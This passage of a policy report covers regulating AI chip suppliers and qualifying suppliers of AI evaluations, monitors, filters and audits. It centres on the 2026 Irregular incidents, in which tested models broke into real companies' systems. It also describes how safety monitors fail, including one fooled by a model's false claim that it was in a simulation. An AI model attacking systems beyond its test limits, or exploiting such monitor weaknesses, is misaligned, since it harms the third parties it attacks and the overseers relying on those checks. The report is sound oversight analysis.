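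The act's reporting duties start on 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties start on 11 December 2027. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. An American nuclear supplier, by comparison, has 60 days to evaluate a deviation before its shorter deadlines begin. Fines under the act for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

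Under the act, makers of most products assess their own compliance, but listed categories face stricter rules. Firewalls and tamper-resistant processors need an outside assessment, while makers of switches and of some processors with security functions can assess their own products only if they follow recognised standards. A product's category depends on its core function. An accelerator's core function is calculation, so its maker can probably assess it without an outside examiner, even if a laboratory relies on it to protect model weights.

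In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU identify countries of concern and restrict high-risk suppliers from those countries in critical sectors. As in the American laws, a supplier's links to a foreign state would matter more than the quality of its equipment.

China restricts foreign chips in similar ways. In May 2023 its internet regulator announced that products from the American memory maker Micron had failed a security review, and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It did not publish the technical findings, so other buyers couldn't judge whether the memory had a real flaw. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. A state evaluation centre also publishes a list of processors it considers "safe and reliable" for official use.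 The first list, published in December 2023, contained only Chinese companies' processors. The list is formally an approval scheme, but foreign companies have good reason to suspect that it serves industrial policy as well as security.

### Which power could carry a safety requirement?

The table shows what each power lets a government examine now and how the power would have to change before a government could use it to test accelerators. The last column is a matter of judgement, and lawyers could dispute some of it.

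| Power | What the government examines | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| FCC Covered List | National security risk from a supplier or place of production | Act of Congress |
| Commerce power over foreign technology | Risk from suppliers linked to foreign adversaries | Act of Congress to cover other suppliers |
| Approval of chip designers | Risk of diversion | Commerce rule for security; probably an act of Congress for reliability |
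| US defence purchasing | Whatever the contract requires | New contract terms under the purchasing rules |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Cybersecurity of the product | Commission act for outside assessment; new legislation for reliability |

The Cyber Resilience Act is the best fit because it already binds the maker directly and concerns the product itself. The Commission can add categories to the list of important products through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The Commission could use this power to put data-centre accelerators and management controllers in the class that needs outside assessment. Assessors would then need a standard detailed enough to test against, such as the S.O.L.I.D. baseline with added requirements for memory isolation and attestation.

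The act would still leave gaps. Silent calculation errors are a reliability problem, so the EU would probably need new legislation to set a limit on them. The act also applies to products that companies put on the market, so a cloud company that designs accelerators only for its own data centres could fall outside it.

In the United States, defence contracts are the easiest place to start because Congress has already asked for the framework. The approval system for chip designers would reach much further, since designers depend on the foundries that have to enforce it. The Commerce Department could require an independent firmware review before approving a designer, and it can issue export rules without advance notice or public comment. The legal argument for requiring a review would be reasonable for features that stop a foreign state from stealing model weights, because the 2018 export-control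 law is about national security and foreign policy. It would be much weaker for calculation errors in a chip that an American company uses at home.

Using the approval system this way could also be harsh, because a designer that failed a firmware review might lose access to its foundry for every advanced chip it makes, including phone processors. Commerce could avoid this by limiting the requirement to data-centre accelerators and giving designers time to fix the problems the reviewer finds.

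The Chip Security Act would only add tracking of exported chips. Foley & Lardner's *The Growth Equity Docket Vol. 1 No. 12* (2026) cites a forecast that the export measures might not pass until early 2027. To also require accelerators used in the United States to meet a safety standard, Congress would have to name a regulator and give it authority over products sold domestically.

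## How should suppliers of AI evaluations and safety tools be qualified?

AI laboratories also depend on outside companies for safety tooling, the products and services used to test, filter, monitor or audit AI systems. A poor test can lead a laboratory to release a dangerous model, and a badly contained test can do harm while running. In 2026, models from four large laboratories got into real organisations' computers during tests that a single supplier, Irregular, had set up.

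### What each supplier could get wrong

| Supplier | What it provides | What it could get wrong | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test builder | Tasks, and the isolated computers on which a model attempts them | The tasks measure the wrong skill, or the computers connect to the internet | Anyone who checks the connections; otherwise perhaps only a victim |
| Evaluator | Runs the tests and interprets the results | It misses a dangerous ability | Possibly nobody, until someone misuses the model |
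| Filter maker | Software that blocks dangerous requests or answers | It blocks harmless requests or lets dangerous ones through | Users notice harmless requests being blocked |
| Monitor maker | Software that watches a model's actions and alerts staff | It stays silent, or raises so many false alarms that staff ignore it | Staff notice the false alarms |
| Auditor | An independent opinion on a laboratory's claims and practices | It accepts a false claim | Another auditor who repeats the work, or an investigator after an accident |

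A laboratory can't judge suppliers of AI evaluations and safety tools by waiting for complaints, because the most dangerous mistakes are often the hardest to notice. If a filter blocks a student's chemistry homework, the student complains, but someone who gets a dangerous answer has reason to keep quiet. Similarly, a monitor that has missed an attack looks the same as one that had no attack to detect.

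Some companies fill several of these roles. Irregular both builds and runs tests, which saves time but removes one chance for a second company to inspect the test environment. It would make sense to bar companies from auditing tests they built, just as American nuclear auditors may not audit areas they are responsible for.

### The Irregular incidents

Irregular, founded in Tel Aviv in 2023, tests how well unreleased AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In these tests, a model tries to break into a fictional company's computers on a simulated network. The laboratory switches off some of the model's usual safeguards so that the test measures everything the model can do. The testers therefore have to seal the network off from the internet, unless they deliberately allow access.

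Irregular left a connection open by mistake. In one test, the fictional company also shared its name with a real website. Some models reached and attacked real systems, in most cases treating them as part of the exercise.

Nobody reported the incidents for months. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a separate escape by its own models. Anthropic found three incidents and told Irregular on 27 July. A later assessment by Anthropic added a fourth, from January 2026, which the first search missed because it did not cover all the relevant records.

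Irregular told OpenAI about its incident on 29 July (OpenAI, 2026) and also told Meta about one. Google's case became public last. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google confirmed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' protected systems in May. Google had not announced this earlier because it believed its safety checks had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

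| Company | How it learned | Its explanation | What it changed or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own search of test records | A misunderstanding with Irregular | Live monitoring; new requirements for outside testers |
| OpenAI | Irregular told it | A misconfigured test environment | A review of its approach to outside testing |
| Meta | Irregular told it | A misconfiguration by Irregular | An investigation and a public retrospective |
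| Google | Reports differ | The model believed the websites were part of the test | Worked with Irregular on changes to the tests |
| Irregular | Anthropic told it | Unintended internet access, and a human error over the name | Disabled the test; more manual review of models' actions |

Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* reports that Irregular told Google of the incidents at the end of July. The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test* reports Google's statement that it detected them itself that month. The difference matters for qualification because a laboratory that can find its supplier's mistakes is much safer than one that has to wait to be told about them.

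### Who was responsible for containment?

Irregular provided the test environment, so the open connection was primarily its mistake. Hamit (2026) reports in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* that a Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Irregular accepts in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it unintentionally made internet access available. It says it normally checks that a fictional name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but missed this one because the website wasn't widely known.

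The laboratories' share of the responsibility is harder to establish. Anthropic told the model in its instructions that it had no internet access, so the company was relying on a condition that nobody had properly confirmed. Anthropic says that neither company knew about the open connection and that both could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. It adds in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had monitored some high-risk tests live but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of records afterwards. OpenAI described no checks of its own in its announcement, and the press reports of Meta's and Google's statements mention none.

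None of the five companies appears to have said which of them had agreed to confirm that the network was sealed. A member of the US Congress asked Anthropic who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs (Casar, 2026). In a well-run nuclear purchase, the specification would have listed the sealed network as a requirement, and the quality plan would have named the person who had to verify it. The laboratory could then have made the start of testing a hold point, so that no model ran until someone had signed to confirm the check.

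Anthropic now says it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone, which is close to a nuclear operator's position.

Irregular's account has also drawn criticism. Irregular says the problem came from a single test scenario, but Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different one. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular gave no total number of incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that outsiders can't verify the improvements without dates, named people responsible for the corrections or criteria for judging them. A customer considering Irregular for its next test would need that information but could ask for it in confidence.

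All four laboratories used the same supplier, Irregular, so its mistake affected them all. Sharing a supplier also helped the warning spread, since Irregular told OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. The laboratories could benefit more from the arrangement by auditing Irregular together, as American nuclear utilities do with their suppliers.

Government evaluators can make similar mistakes. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave models internet access to make a test more realistic. OpenAI reports that the institute found 19 events in which models went beyond the test's intended limits, two of them involving an OpenAI model. The institute had not told the models how they could use the internet. But its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity about an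 hour later. Live monitoring is probably much of the reason detection took three days here rather than several months.

### What should a laboratory examine?

**Containment** should come first for anyone who tests a model's ability to attack computers. Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models after the incidents, and resumed them under practices it asks every outside tester using reduced cyber safeguards to accept:

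- The test runs in an isolated environment with no internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation.
- The tester has the model look for weaknesses in the environment beforehand, under close human supervision.
- The tester confirms that each task is solvable, because a model that can't finish a task often looks for a way round it.
- The instructions state which targets and actions are allowed.
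- A monitor watches the model during the test and ends the run if it goes outside those limits.

The laboratory should confirm the first condition itself, for example by trying to reach one of its own servers from each computer in the test environment. This would take little time and would have been a better check than asking Irregular whether the network was sealed. The laboratory would have to repeat the check whenever the tester changed the environment.

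American agencies now recommend similar controls. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents, which are models that can act by themselves. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, these include limiting network access to approved addresses, trying to defeat the monitors before relying on them, and having independent outsiders assess the controls. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that organisations should expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. A tester that assumes its model won't look for an open connection would not meet this standard.

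**Competence** is harder to verify because nobody knows everything a new model can do. One approach would be to give the evaluator a model with a known flaw and see whether it finds the flaw. Anthropic, for example, deliberately trained a model in 80 flawed environments where it could cheat, and the model became willing to attack simulated systems to succeed at its tasks. An evaluator that reported no problem with this model would have failed an easy test. Passing would be weaker evidence, since a deliberate flaw may be easier to find than an accidental one.

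Competent evaluators also need enough time. Irregular says it usually has 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulations. A laboratory that sets such a deadline should check that the supplier still has time to inspect its environment and read the suspicious records. Otherwise the deadline may cause these checks to fail.

**Security** matters because evaluators have access to unreleased models with some safeguards switched off. Anyone who stole an evaluator's access keys could use such a model to attack someone. The laboratory should check who holds the keys, how quickly it can cancel them, and whether the model under test could reach them. Anthropic now wants testers to keep the keys outside the test environment.

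**Independence** matters most when the evaluator's opinion affects whether a model is released. The laboratory usually pays the evaluator and controls its access to the model, and research in other industries has found that auditors report fewer problems when the company they are auditing pays them. Independence would not have prevented the Irregular incidents, because there is no sign that anyone left the connection open to please a customer. A laboratory should give independence more weight when choosing an auditor than when choosing a company that only builds test environments.

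### Testing filters and monitors on new cases

Buyers need to qualify a filter or monitor itself, as well as check that its maker is competent. The maker's own test results can be too favourable because it has usually tuned the software to do well on the cases it knows. The buyer or an independent laboratory should therefore assemble new cases and keep them secret. Much of the work is finding ordinary cases, such as harmless chemistry questions, because the test has to measure how often the software raises a false alarm as well as how often it misses something dangerous.

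The sampling formula from commercial-grade dedication gives the number of cases a test needs. To be 95% confident that a monitor misses fewer than 10% of dangerous cases, a tester needs 29 dangerous cases, and the monitor must catch them all. To be equally confident that its false-alarm rate is below 0.01%, the tester needs almost 30,000 ordinary cases, and the monitor must raise no false alarms. Ordinary cases are easy to collect, but real dangerous ones are so rare that the tester will have to stage most of them. The result then depends on how closely the staged cases resemble real ones.

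Anthropic's tests of its own monitors after the incidents show why a few cases are not enough to qualify a monitor. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents, but Anthropic built them after learning of the first three. A monitor that catches only 37% of such cases would have about a 5% chance of catching three out of three.

Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed one of the incidents because the model had written that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. A buyer should therefore test monitors on cases in which the model gives a convincing but false explanation. The buyer should also avoid relying on two monitors that read the same explanation, since a false one could cause both to miss an incident.

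A filter can pass every test and still give no protection where it is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this happened on platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that this increased real-world risk, but said the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown gaps exist. After installing a filter, the operator should send harmless test requests through every route to the model, including those used by contractors and evaluators, to confirm that they reach the filter.

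### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor with a low false-alarm rate can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm if the behaviour it is meant to detect is much rarer than its false alarms. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations.

Suppose a tester runs 100,000 simulations and a model goes outside the limits in ten of them. A monitor that catches 90% of these cases raises nine correct alarms and misses one. If it also raises a false alarm in 1% of the other 99,990 simulations, it produces about 1,000 false alarms. Only nine of the roughly 1,009 alarms are real, or about one in 112.

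In general, if a fraction *p* of cases is dangerous, the monitor catches a fraction *s* of those and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, the share of its alarms that are real is:

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The table applies this to the same 100,000 simulations with better monitors.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
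| 0.1% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

The worst of these monitors is still useful. If a person needs ten minutes to review a simulation, reviewing all 100,000 would take about 16,700 hours, but reviewing only those with alarms would take about 170. However, a reviewer who has dismissed 100 false alarms in a row may dismiss the real one too. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

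A second check can reduce the reviewers' work. If another monitor with the same error rates examines only the 1,009 alarms, and the two monitors make their mistakes independently, the second will pass on about eight real cases and ten false ones. But the pair will miss about two of the ten real cases, up from one with the first monitor alone.

When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records, it first flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and a Claude model then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, which together involved seven runs, and no others as serious. Most of the flagged records were not errors, since a model may have good reason to use the internet. A search may therefore have to sort through a lot of harmless activity to find a few incidents.

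Cyber tests are particularly hard to monitor because the model is supposed to behave like an attacker. Irregular says existing tools flag most of the legitimate attacks in its simulations. A buyer should therefore measure a monitor's false-alarm rate on the kind of work it will watch, because a rate measured on office tasks could be far lower than the rate on cyber tests.

### Levels of assurance for auditors

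*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for auditing the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors would use confidential information to check a company's claims about safety and security, and would evaluate its practices against relevant standards. Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence readers should place in it.

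| Level | What the auditors can establish | Position in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of particular systems, relying heavily on what the company tells them | Baseline for frontier developers now |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| AAL-3 | The full range of systems, practices and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
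| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived them about anything important | Not yet feasible |

These levels describe the audit, so even an excellent auditor can provide only low assurance if the laboratory refuses access. A laboratory that advertises an audit should have to state the audit's level along with the auditor's name.

Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit, to help keep them independent. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a laboratory to shop around for a lenient auditor. People would have to wait before moving from a laboratory to an auditor, or from an auditor to a laboratory. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the laboratory, but do not choose one in their main recommendations.

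Auditors could choose their own tests and change the scope if they found a problem. Their conclusions would lapse when an important assumption stopped being true, for example after a major change to the model. This would prevent a laboratory from using an old audit to support a new product, though someone would have to notice the change.

An accreditation programme would certify auditors by tier and speciality. A separate non-profit body, with government-approved standards, would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues model this body on the one that oversees auditors of American listed companies. The new body could repeat a sample of audits, as the FAA does when it inspects aircraft alongside Boeing's own employees.

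Some of the proposal's authors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could benefit from greater demand for audits. One of these organisations, the non-profit evaluator METR, will also investigate the Anthropic incidents under an agreement that gives it wide access to records and lets employees share confidential information with it. The agreement lasts eight weeks, and any extension needs both sides' consent. Anthropic says it will give METR as much time as it needs, but a stronger agreement would let METR extend the investigation without Anthropic's consent.

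### What the law requires

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act sets the clearest legal duty concerning suppliers of AI components. The provider of a high-risk AI system must have a written agreement with any company that supplies tools, services, components or processes for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the act. Suppliers that offer their tools to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model.

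Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, which the act treats as high-risk, and buys a filter to remove discriminatory answers. Its agreement with the filter's maker might require the maker to share test results and explain each update. The act's preamble mentions testing and evaluation among the services such suppliers provide, so an outside evaluator could need an agreement too. But Article 25 does not require the supplier to prove its competence or achieve a particular error rate.

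Article 25 also covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, so it would not automatically apply to a cyber test of an unreleased general-purpose model. An EU amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

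American state legislators have considered rules for auditors in bills including Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let California's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report misconduct by auditors.

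The two California approaches carry different risks. Enrolment identifies auditors to buyers, and complaints may expose bad ones, but enrolment doesn't show that an auditor is competent. Certification with legal protection gives developers a much stronger reason to seek an audit, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier. A victim could also lose a lawsuit because a certifier made a mistake.

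The heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Because the accord is voluntary, a company that broke it by dismissing its auditor would not be breaking the law.

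### Is it too early to accredit evaluators?

Accreditation could mislead people if the accredited firms use tests that don't work. A laboratory might release a model because an accredited evaluator found nothing wrong, when no available test would have found the problem. Anthropic's checks before release, for example, did not show that its models would behave as badly as they did in the incidents, and the company describes building tests that predict real behaviour as an unsolved research problem. Early accreditation could also entrench today's methods, since a firm that has paid to meet one standard has little reason to want a better one.

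Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become a checkbox exercise. They propose stating the level of assurance, publishing independent assessments of auditors' work and revising the standards as methods improve. This would help expert readers, but others may see only the word "accredited". The "approved product" listing for reviewed firmware carries the same risk.

Accreditation can begin before the research problem is solved, because many of a supplier's duties don't depend on solving it. An assessor can already check whether a test network is sealed, whether the evaluator protects its access keys, and who pays it. The Irregular incidents came from an ordinary failure of this kind. Laboratories already use evaluators, so delaying accreditation would leave each laboratory to judge its suppliers alone, as four did with Irregular.

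Accreditors could therefore start by assessing containment, security and independence, and state that accreditation does not cover the evaluator's conclusions about a model. They could add particular methods once someone had measured their error rates on new cases. A monitor for unexpected internet connections might qualify fairly soon, because testers can stage thousands of connections and count how many it misses. A test for whether a model would deceive its developers should wait, because nobody yet has a reliable set of correct answers to check it against.
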